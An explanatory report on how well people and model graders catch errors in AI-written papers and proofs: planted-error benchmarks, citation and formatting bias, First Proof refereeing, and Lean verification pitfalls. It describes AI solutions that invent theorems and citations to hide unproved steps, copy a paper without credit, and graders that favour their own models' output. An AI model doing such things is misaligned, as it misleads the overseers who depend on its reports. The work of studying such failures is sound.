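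The third step makes these miss rates unusually high. It removed 61% of Gemini's errors and 93% of GPT-5's, leaving only errors that one of the models had already missed. The 39.1% is therefore GPT-5's score on hard cases, not an estimate of how many errors it finds in general.

GPT-5 found 31% of the errors it had missed during screening. Conditions differed, since the screening used the papers' source files and a stricter rule for what counted as a hit. But a model's output also varies from run to run, so a second attempt can catch errors that the first one missed.

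Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) saw the same benefit from repetition in *Beyond Imitation*, which tested whether systems that write peer reviews would mention a planted error without being told there was one. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to map how the statements in each of 257 papers from five AI conferences depend on one another. GPT-4.1 then rewrote a passage so that it contradicted the original. In one paper, a method that needed no training became one that "requires extensive training". The full set had 1,164 contradictions.

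Each system wrote several reviews of a paper, usually four, and got credit if at least one review identified the contradiction, as judged by OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers' own system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, found 28% of the contradictions with one review and 41% with four, and the share was still rising at six reviews. Three older systems that run on OpenAI models found about 6%.

To separate the effect of the model from that of the system's design, the researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 into one of the older systems. That system's share rose from 6% to 16%. They credit the new model, but they also stopped cutting papers short to fit the input limit, so some of the improvement may come from giving the system the whole paper.

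The new system caught 73% of contradictions of a paper's main claims, but only 15% of those of details five steps away from a main claim on the map. The system may have concentrated on the main claims, but some of the more remote changes may also have left little evidence in the paper. One changed several settings of an experiment, including the number of steps, which it raised from two to five. Five is a reasonable number, so a reader could notice the change only if the paper mentioned the original settings elsewhere.

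### Errors that authors and referees missed

The best evidence in favor of model graders comes from tests on published papers. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker in which GPT-5 lists a paper's objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and text that conflicts with a table, then tries to remove false alarms in a second pass. On 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences (ICLR and NeurIPS) and a journal (TMLR), it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99% of the papers.

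The researchers checked 316 of these flags by hand and confirmed 263, a *precision* of 83.2%. Precision is the share of a grader's flags that point to real errors. It also depends on how common errors are, so it is not one minus the false alarm rate. The checker flagged one paper for describing a dataset as containing 30 million pairs of items, when the true figure was about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the information about the dataset's size must have come from its training.

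To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-written. The checker found 60.0% of them on average over three runs. It did best on formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

As a rough estimate, if both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes, of which the checker would find 3.9 and miss 2.6. The precision figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers were judging their own tool and sampled only papers with at least one flag that the checker rated potentially substantive. They measured recall using errors they had devised themselves.

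The human annotators classed 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning they could affect a result or mislead a reader. The rest were minor, and referees may have noticed some of them and decided they weren't worth reporting. Even so, dozens of potentially substantive mistakes got through peer review at some of the field's most selective venues, and the mistakes in the 11 OpenAI preprints got through internal review.

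Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, set models the harder task of finding a critical error that had led a paper's authors to withdraw it from a public preprint server. They chose papers where the author's note identified the error and a reader could in principle detect it from the paper alone. The test set had 245 papers, about half of them in mathematics. Referees may not have seen these papers, but their authors had missed the errors before posting.

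Five models from spring 2025 could each report up to five critical problems per paper. A model scored a hit if two model judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that one of those problems was exactly the one in the author's note. When the models read PDFs, o3 had the highest recall, 48.2%, and cost about six cents per paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 39.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 11.0%, largely because it reported no problems in 65% of the papers.

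o3 would have been credited with finding the author's error in 80.4% of the papers if Gemini had been the only judge, but in 50.2% if o3 had been the only judge. The researchers noticed that Gemini sometimes made connections that the text didn't support, such as treating an unnumbered equation in one model's report as the equation 13 in the author's note. Anyone who uses a model to count the errors another model found should check a sample by hand, as Xi and colleagues did.

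Precision was much lower than in the study of published papers. Both judges accepted only 29.5% of the problems that o3 reported, a rough estimate because no person checked the reports. The tasks also differed. Bianchi and colleagues counted any objective mistake, however small, and used a second pass to remove false alarms. Zhang and Abernethy asked for critical problems and took the first list the model produced. A model asked for up to five critical problems is unlikely to achieve high precision on a paper that has only one.

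Model graders probably find more errors when asked for them directly. Teo and colleagues ran their reviewing system on 211 of the same withdrawn papers, and its reviews named the exact problem the author had identified in only 16% of them. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different models. But Xi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find planted flaws when asked to review a paper and did better when asked to look for errors. An overseer who wants to know whether a report is correct should therefore ask the grader to look for errors, and ask separately for any opinion on the report's quality.

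### Whether planted errors are easier to find

Most of these miss rates come from planted errors. Graders might miss natural errors more often or less often, and there are good arguments for either.

Planted errors can stand out from the text around them. People who read 50 of the contradictions in *Beyond Imitation* judged that 34% did not flow naturally from the surrounding text. A planted error may also conflict with the rest of the paper, because the author wrote the rest with the correct version in mind, so a grader can catch it by checking consistency. Natural errors are often consistent with the rest of the paper, because an author who believes a wrong formula will use it throughout, as in the trial memo.

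On the other hand, researchers can make planted errors as hard to find as they like, and Xi and colleagues removed the easy ones. Natural errors include careless slips that are too obvious for anyone to bother planting.

Teo and colleagues argue that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, and write that every system they tested did worse on real mistakes, but their figures only partly support this.

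| System | Planted contradictions found | Withdrawn papers: exact problem found | Withdrawn papers: similar problem found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' system | 41.0% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| LLM-Review | 6.4% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| AI Reviewer | 6.5% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview | 6.0% | 5.7% | 18.5% |

The claim holds for the first two systems. AI Reviewer did better on the withdrawn papers by either standard, and AgentReview did about three times as well on them by the looser one. But the two sets also differ in subject, since the planted errors are in papers on AI, which these systems were designed to review, while the withdrawn papers are mostly in mathematics and physics. Authors' notes can also be vague. The only detail in one is "a flaw in Lemma 9", and a review that questioned the proof of that lemma got no credit under the strict standard.

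So neither kind of error is reliably easier to catch. How an error came about seems to matter less than whether it conflicts with something else on the page, how central it is and how the researchers selected it. An overseer can't apply a miss rate from one of these tests to a different kind of document.

### References, formatting and tone

Readers in the citation experiment trusted answers more when the answers included references, even random ones. Researchers have run similar tests on model graders, with conflicting results.

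In the most recent of these studies, *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave graders pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. For 500 pairs based on questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, they added invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. For another set, based on school-level mathematics problems, they gave the wrong answer professional formatting, with typeset equations and labelled steps.

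| Grader | Chose the right answer despite citations on the wrong one | Chose the right answer despite formatting on the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 91.2% |

When the wrong answer had citations, Gemma did no better than chance. The researchers give no scores for the same pairs without the citations, so the table doesn't show how much of the poor performance was due to them. The gap between the two columns may also reflect the questions more than the cues. Current models can easily solve school mathematics problems, and a grader that can solve the problem doesn't need surface cues. Similarly, the meaningless equation in Eriksson's experiment did not impress readers with technical degrees.

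Ye and colleagues asked six models from 2024 to choose between two answers, then added a fake citation to one answer and asked again. As a baseline, they also repeated the original question unchanged. ChatGPT gave the same verdict in 66% of cases when the fake citation was added, compared with 91% when the question was repeated. For GPT-4o the figures were 79% and 93%. GPT-4-Turbo was almost unaffected, at 85% and 86%. Fake web addresses had less influence than fake books or quotations. With only 150 pairs, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

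Feuer and colleagues got the opposite result. They tried to raise a small model's score on a chatbot benchmark, graded by GPT-4o-mini, by adding references to its answers. One version appended genuine references on the general topic, and the other spread five to seven more closely matched references through each answer. The score fell by 49% in the first version and 48% in the second. The grader often called the citations unnecessary and listed them as a reason for marking the answer down.

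Differences in the instructions and questions can explain these seemingly conflicting results. The benchmark told the grader to value concise answers, and many of its questions asked for practical help, for which a reading list is unnecessary. In the other two studies, the invented citations were offered as support for a specific claim that the grader had to accept or reject. References therefore made the grader's verdict more or less favorable depending on the question and the instructions, but in neither case did the grader respond to whether the source existed and supported the claim.

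Graders can also give errors too little weight. Feuer and colleagues found that changing one important fact in each answer, for example by reversing a statement, lowered the score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. When graders scored five criteria separately and then gave an overall verdict, the systems' overall scores correlated almost perfectly with their style scores (0.999) and less closely with their correctness scores (0.88). One wrong fact in a long answer may deserve only a small penalty when ranking chatbots, but an overseer can't use such a score to decide whether a calculation is safe to act on. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that model reviewers have also recommended accepting papers whose problems they had themselves flagged.

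Yin and colleagues tested whether a prompt warning that named the surface cue or a self-correction step could help graders resist it. In self-correction, the grader checked its first verdict for bias and then decided again. Against invented citations, the warning worked better for all three models. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%, while self-correction raised them to 84.4% and 65.6%. Against formatting, the warning slightly lowered all three scores and self-correction slightly raised them.

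Self-correction fixed only 28 of the 106 citation cases that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, while the warning fixed 62. Typically, the model recognised on review that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

The gain from the warning may not carry over to ordinary documents. In this test, the answer with citations was always the wrong one, so a grader that rejected every cited answer would have scored 100%. The researchers did not test whether the warning also makes graders reject correct answers with genuine references. An overseer considering such a warning should test it on both kinds of answer and measure the false alarm rate as well as the miss rate.

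## Checking formulas and written proofs

A reader can often show that a formula is wrong without following its derivation. Several tests take only a minute or two and are worth trying first, because one failure is enough to reject the formula. Passing them proves much less. Written proofs take longer to check. The most detailed evidence on them comes from a 2026 experiment in which about 30 mathematicians refereed 39 AI solutions to research problems and passed 17.

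### Quick tests of a formula

The easiest test is whether the units match. Both sides of an equation must have the same units, and so must any two quantities that are added or compared. If the trial memo had divided σ² by δ, the result would have been in mmHg, and a number of patients can't be in mmHg. The memo's actual formula passes because σ and δ are both in mmHg, so (σ/δ)² has no units. A unit check can't detect a wrong sign, a missing factor of 2 or a wrong power of a pure number.

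The next test is scaling, which checks whether changing one input by a known factor changes the result as it should. Making an average twice as precise takes four times as many measurements, so if patients' readings spread twice as widely, the trial needs four times as many patients to detect the same difference. Doubling σ to 20 in the memo's formula only doubles n, from 31.4 to 62.7, so the formula is wrong. A reader needs to know the rule about averages to catch this error, but not the formula for sample size. The memo's script passes this test despite its mistake, because it squares the ratio and the mistake is in a constant.

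Professional referees use scaling too. In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they have found but not published. One of the problems in Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), *First Proof Second Batch*, concerned maps between four-dimensional boxes, and one AI solution stated two inequalities on its first page. A referee pointed out that scaling both boxes by a factor c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. No such inequality can hold for boxes of every size, because the left side becomes too small when c is large enough and too large when c is small enough, depending on which way the inequality goes. The inequalities in the problem itself pass this test, since both sides scale as c² in one and as c⁴ in the other.

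A third test uses special values, often extreme ones, for which the answer is known or easy to work out. If patients' readings did not vary at all, the formula should give an n of zero, and as δ shrinks towards zero, n should grow without limit. The memo's formula passes both checks. Some special values cannot reveal the error. When σ equals δ, the ratio and its square are both 1, so the wrong formula gives the right answer of 16 patients per group.

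A better choice for checking the memo is 50% power, where the constant 0.84 becomes zero. A trial has an even chance of detecting an effect when the true difference equals the threshold for announcing one. For a two-sided test, this threshold is 1.96 *standard errors*. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the measured difference, σ√(2/n). Setting 5 = 1.96 × 10 × √(2/n) gives 31 patients per group, so the memo's 32 provide little more than 50% power.

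One special case can also refute a general claim. In another First Proof problem, some weights add up to 1, and a biased coin is tossed for each. A weight is kept if its coin lands heads, which happens with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the kept weights have a probability of at least p of adding up to p or more, whatever the weights are. A claim that this holds for every p up to 1/2 would be false, as three equal weights and p = 0.4 show. The total then reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4.

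Such tests cannot expose a flawed proof of a true statement, and the same problem may be an example. The mathematicians who contributed it suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but they could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. A search for counterexamples below 1/3 would probably find nothing. Two AI solutions tried to prove the inequality for this whole range, and the referees rejected both because the proofs rested on lemmas (intermediate results) that were false or unproved.

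A numerical check takes a little longer. For the memo, a reader can generate random readings for 32 patients per group, with a standard deviation of 10 and averages 5 apart, run the two-sided test, and repeat this 10,000 times. The test will detect the difference in about half of the runs. With the script's 50 patients per group, it will do so in about 70%, and with 63, in about 80%.

| Test | Memo's formula (32 per group) | Memo's script (50 per group) |
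|---|---|---|
| Units | Passes | Passes |
| Double σ | Fails: n doubles, but should quadruple | Passes |
| σ = 0, or δ close to 0 | Passes | Passes |
| 50% power | Fails: gives 16, but should give 31 | Fails: gives 22, but should give 31 |
| Simulation | Fails: power is about 50% | Fails: power is about 70% |

A simulation catches any mistake that noticeably changes the result, unless it repeats the mistake. Someone who copied the script's one-sided constant into the simulation would wrongly confirm that 50 patients per group give 80% power. Taking the settings from the trial's requirements rather than the document under review avoids this. None of these tests would reveal that the source for the standard deviation of 10 doesn't exist, because they all take that figure as given.

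### Deriving the result again

A fresh derivation costs more effort, but it also explains where a formula comes from. The memo's takes three steps.

1. The difference between the averages of two groups of n patients has a standard error of σ√(2/n).
2. The test announces a difference when the measured one exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n).
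3. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ)².

The square on σ/δ comes from removing the square root in the last step. A reader who has worked through the derivation will notice both the missing square in the formula and the wrong constant in the script. The derivation ignores some refinements, such as the small correction for estimating σ from the trial's own data, so it confirms the usual approximation, not the exact number.

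It is best to do the derivation without looking at the one in the document, because a step that is already written down is easy to accept. A second AI system may not provide an independent check. In the problem about weights, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) program that ran on the same model relied on much the same pair of lemmas. Both attributed them to papers that, as far as the referees could tell, contain neither. An overseer who used one system to check the other would have found that they agreed.

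### First Proof's second batch

Quick tests can only rule out some of the statements in a proof several pages long, so someone has to read the argument. The second batch of First Proof, whose results appeared in June 2026, is a detailed public record of experts doing so.

Mathematicians contributed ten problems from different fields, each with a solution of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. One expert first refereed each human solution. The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. Three of the systems were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times to attempt, check and revise a solution. One harness returned nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

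About 30 expert referees met at Harvard to judge the solutions, without knowing which system had written which. Each solution had two or three referees, who gave the most weight to correctness. An editorial board then settled on one of four verdicts:

- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors that are easy to correct. A correct solution with terrible writing or citations also belongs here.
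- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but carrying it out would take significant effort.
- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

When referees were unsure whether an error was minor or major, their rule was to call it minor if they were confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the fix.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
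|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus; mainly GPT-5.5 Pro) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA; GPT-5.5 Pro) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton; Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, meaning a solution that received one of the top two verdicts. Momus's score may understate its ability, because its developers reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of the run.

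At least five of the 22 rejected solutions admitted that they were incomplete, so not all of the failures could fool a reader. Others claimed a full proof, including one that the referees said contained an error a non-expert would find hard to isolate.

The organisers planted no errors, so nobody knows how many mistakes the referees missed. The referees had several advantages over most reviewers. Each was a specialist in the problem's field, they could ask each other mathematical questions, and their comments often compare a solution with the author's own. Even so, one referee found the technical arguments in a flawless solution "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that some solutions in the project's informal first batch were nearly impossible to vet, which was one reason for organising formal refereeing.

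### Reading a proof from its hardest step

The referees repeatedly saw solutions that covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. One solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of dependence, explained the easy material at length, but its crucial step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works. Another solution to the same problem presented the missing step as a known fact and cited two references, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but they found no proof in the literature and judged that proving it would take substantial work.

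The most extreme case came from the problem about four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem", attributed it to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by the problem's author, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such statement. The invented theorem was essentially equivalent to the problem, so the solution assumed what it was supposed to prove. A reader who checked only whether each line followed from the previous one would have missed the error.

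In a subtler case, the solution had to prove that a process that changes randomly over time has at most one stable long-run distribution. It correctly identified the key property and cited a real, relevant paper for it. But it claimed that the paper's result holds for every starting state, when it holds only for *almost every* state. The error amounted to leaving out the word "almost", but the whole difficulty of the proof was in handling the exceptions that word allows.

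A likely reason for this pattern is that routine steps appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model can reproduce them, while the hard step in a new problem appears nowhere. OpenAI's prompt may also have contributed. It told the model not to return until it had a complete proof, and allowed it to support any intermediate statement with a proof or a careful citation. A model that can't prove the hard step can seem to comply by citing something.

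Reading from the first line to the last therefore uses up a reader's attention on the parts that are most likely to be right. It is better to find the hardest step first, and there are several ways to do this:

- Ask someone who knows the problem where the difficulty lies, before anyone reads the AI's solution. First Proof's contributors wrote such statements in advance. Those who set the matroid problem predicted that AI systems would have more trouble verifying the required construction than finding it. None of the four solutions passed.
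- Look for places where the detail suddenly thins out, or where a phrase such as "by standard arguments" or a citation replaces a proof.
- Compare each lemma with the theorem. If a lemma is about as strong as the theorem, all of the difficulty is in the lemma.
- Check that the solution proves the statement in the problem. One solution proved a weaker theorem, and another used an invented definition of the central concept.

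A solution can give too much detail and still be correct. One that passed explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. A grader who finds no error in a proof's hardest step still needs to read the rest, because a sign error can occur anywhere. OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts failed because of a sign error.

An expert who reads an entire proof may still check less of it than others assume. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes referee reports in which some reviewers worked through constants or lemmas, while others focused on the proof's structure, writing or sources. A reviewer's approval is more useful if it lists the steps they checked.

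### Missing and false citations

The referees noted problems with references in more than half of the 39 solutions. At least a dozen solutions had a citation that was wrong, did not support the claim or did not exist, even though the harnesses tried to check their citations. A false citation in a proof often also leaves a step unproved.

Missing citations were another problem. Richard Schwartz set a problem about Möbius bands, and three systems solved it by adapting a recent paper of his. Two did not cite the paper, and one of these followed it line by line in places, down to the labels in its diagrams. The third cited it only as background for another part of the proof. All three solutions were correct and received "minor revisions", though the report says that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

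Missing citations also make a correct proof harder to check. One solution in algebraic combinatorics presented some results from recent papers as standard. Its bibliography included the papers, but the text had no citations linking them to the results, so a referee had to find the source of each result before comparing the two.

### The third batch

First Proof (2026) published the results of the third batch on October 14, and they were much better. Thirty reviewers graded five systems on ten new problems. For the first time, wrong answers could lose points, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they had no correct solution. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists all five systems' scores.

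| System | Correct solutions out of 10 |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (mainly GPT-6 Astra) | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) | 4 |
| Siege (Claude Opus 5.5) | 3, with 5 left blank |
| Humanize (Kimi K3, an open-weight model) | 0 |

ProofCouncil passed six problems in the second batch, and OpenAI's model passed five. The problems were different from those in the first batch, so part of the improvement could be because they were easier, although contributors could now submit longer proofs (up to 12 pages).

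Referees were still needed even though systems could leave a problem blank. Siege left the most problems blank, but two of the five solutions it submitted were wrong. Every solution from Humanize contained major errors. The leading systems cited earlier work much better than in the second batch, but the reviewers judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

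Refereeing is hard to scale up. Two or three referees for each of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 would have to write about 1,400 to 2,200 reports in total. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 14 proofs had needed repairs, in addition to the three that OpenAI withdrew, and that this is normal at the frontier of mathematics. Some of the manuscripts came with a formal proof that a program can check. For the others, the obvious alternative to many experts is a model grader.

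### How well models grade proofs

Model graders do very well when they only have to compare a short final answer with the correct one. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this on 800 answers to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their grader, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted one of 275 wrong answers (a miss rate of 0.4%) and rejected eight of 525 correct ones (a false alarm rate of 1.5%). But a faulty argument can reach the right answer, and many problems ask for a proof instead of a final answer.

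*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models grade the proofs themselves. Experts scored 435 AI-written proofs of 145 competition problems, each from 0 to 7. Six models then scored the same proofs with a reference solution, a marking scheme giving the points for each step, both, or neither. The table gives the average gap, in points, between the model's score and the experts'.

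| Grader | Both | Marking scheme only | Reference solution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 1.83 | 2.37 | 3.00 |

All six models graded worst when they had neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution. The marking scheme helped more, probably because a reference solution shows one correct route but not how many points an incomplete attempt should get. Without either, the models were all too generous on average. On the weakest proofs, which experts had scored from 0 to 2, o3 gave 1.7 points too many.

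The marking scheme may have helped partly because the experts had used the same one. When the researchers gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its scores moved further from the experts'. An overseer who writes a new scheme will therefore probably gain less.

The researchers' best grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 both kinds of help and takes the median of five runs. Taking the median reduced the average gap from 0.98 points for a typical single run to 0.93. Where ProofGrader disagreed with the experts, the researchers found that it sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods but whose central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as small gaps in justification.

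When o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 graded proofs by all three models, each was least accurate on its own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many on average, but was almost unbiased on those by o3. A model may miss mistakes that it would make itself, so a grader from a different model family is safer.

A proof grader can rank models well and still misjudge many individual proofs, because random errors partly cancel when scores are averaged. Luong and colleagues also built ProofAutoGrader, which gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average scores for 14 AI models correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on a basic set of problems and 0.93 on an advanced set, where 1 would be perfect. These figures look much better than the earlier ones, but each average covers 30 problems, which shrinks random errors by a factor of about 5.5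 (the square root of 30). A grader that was typically wrong by two points on each proof, in either direction, would typically be wrong by less than 0.4 on the average.

The same researchers tested graders on 1,000 individual proofs, this time without a reference solution or guidelines. The graders had to classify each proof as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The best grader, o3, chose the same category as the experts 54% of the time, compared with 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 25% for random guessing. Luong and colleagues recommend using their automatic grader alongside human checking when the grade of an individual proof matters.

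Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested newer models on Trojan-Bench, a set of 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with deliberate errors that range from imprecise notation to unjustified use of a lemma. They measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*, which compares how far apart two graders' scores are with how far apart they would be by chance:

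κ = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the differences, one disagreement of four points counts as much as 16 disagreements of one point. Two human experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none scored above 0.53 without them. Some smaller models did better without the extra material, because when they had it, they failed to follow the reference solution and invented things instead.

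Even with help, models still tended to grade too generously. A closer comparison of four models used each one's most common score from 16 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. The researchers then had the model argue for each possible score from 0 to 7 and judge repeatedly which argument was fairest, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from about 0.45 to 0.63. The benchmark is small, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

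These tests mostly measure partial credit, which is harder to judge than whether a proof is correct. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading without a reference solution, was too generous to weak and partly correct proofs but separated them fairly well from nearly complete ones. They suggest that a model can often detect that a proof is incomplete without being able to judge how close it is to working, especially if the model can't finish the proof using the same approach. An overseer who only needs to accept or reject proofs may therefore get better results than the scores above suggest.

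The kind of verdict a grader should give depends on how the verdict will be used. Ma and colleagues had graders pick the best of 16 proofs of the same problem. A grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" chose proofs that averaged 2.5 points out of 7, because it couldn't rank proofs within the same category. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.1, close to the 4.6 that experts could have achieved.

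New research usually has no reference solution, and a good marking scheme is hard to write without one. The results obtained without these aids are therefore more relevant, though they come from competition problems. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports a small test on research papers, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated the severity of problems in proofs from withdrawn conference submissions. Reviewers had found a flaw in some of the proofs and described the others as correct. Given one proof of each kind, the model would rate the flawed one as worse 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was instructed to quote the passage behind every objection, so a person can go straight to the suspected error.

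## Checking a proof that a computer has verified

A computer can check every step of a proof once someone has written it in a formal language. This replaces most of the reading that First Proof's referees had to do, and it catches errors like the sign error in OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts. A person still has to check whether the computer verified the right theorem, which may take a few minutes but for some theorems means reading thousands of lines of definitions.

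### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

Someone writes the theorem as a *formal statement*, using definitions from Mathlib (Lean's main library) or new ones. They then write a *formal proof*, usually as a series of short commands that Lean expands into elementary logical steps. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from fixed rules. If every step passes, the result is a *machine-checked proof*.

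The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, regardless of who wrote it or how it looks. Some of First Proof's rejected solutions used a vague phrase or a false citation at the hardest step, but Lean requires a proof of that step or an explicit assumption that a simple command can reveal. Honest mistakes in the software that expands a proof's commands do no harm either, because the kernel checks the expanded steps. As ammkrn explains in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, users have to trust only the kernel that checks their proof, and a capable amateur could write another kernel.

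A reviewer still has to check whether the formal statement and its definitions match the paper's claim, which assumptions the proof uses, and whether the kernel has a bug.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean's website demonstrates the language with a proof that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The version below has a small mistake in the definition of a prime. In Lean's notation, ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there exists", ∧ "and", ¬ "not" and ∣ "divides".

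```lean
def IsPrime (p : Nat) := ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ d ∣ p

theorem has_prime_factor : ∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ p ∣ n :=
  fun n _ => ⟨1, fun _ h1 h2 => absurd h2 (Nat.lt_asymm h1), Nat.one_dvd n⟩
```

The definition counts p as prime if no number strictly between 1 and p divides it. It should also require p to be greater than 1. No whole number lies strictly between 1 and 1, so 1 counts as prime here, and 1 divides everything. The proof therefore takes only one line, using 1 as the prime factor of every n. A real proof has to show that a number that isn't prime has a smaller divisor greater than 1, and that this divisor has a prime factor.

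Every step of the one-line proof is valid, so the kernel accepts it. The theorem's name and statement look right, and in a large project the faulty definition could be in a different file.

Sonny tried six such tricks in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, five of which seemed to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three used misleading definitions or types and passed every automated check, including one by a second kernel, so only a person reading the statement and definitions could catch them. Automated checks exposed the other three, which relied on hidden assumptions or skipped the kernel.

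Some mistakes in stating a theorem can be detected because they make it impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it would pass a sound kernel. When a mistake makes a theorem too easy, a proof can still pass, so checking the proof doesn't reveal the mistake.

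### Four questions

The Xena post lists four questions to ask before accepting that a theorem is correct because someone checked it in Lean:

1. Does the Lean statement match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs a reader who knows both Lean and the subject.

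### Comparing the statement with the paper

The reviewer finds the main theorem in the Lean code, ignores its proof, and compares its assumptions and conclusion with those in the paper. Then the reviewer looks up every definition the statement uses. Definitions from Mathlib are fairly safe, because experts have checked them carefully, but the reviewer has to read any others.

The amount of reading varies enormously. One of OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain strip. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib, not counting any proof.

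The first thing to check is whether the Lean code states the paper's main theorem. In OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts, about 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena, and 42% had a complete formal proof, according to Leech and colleagues. Of some 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

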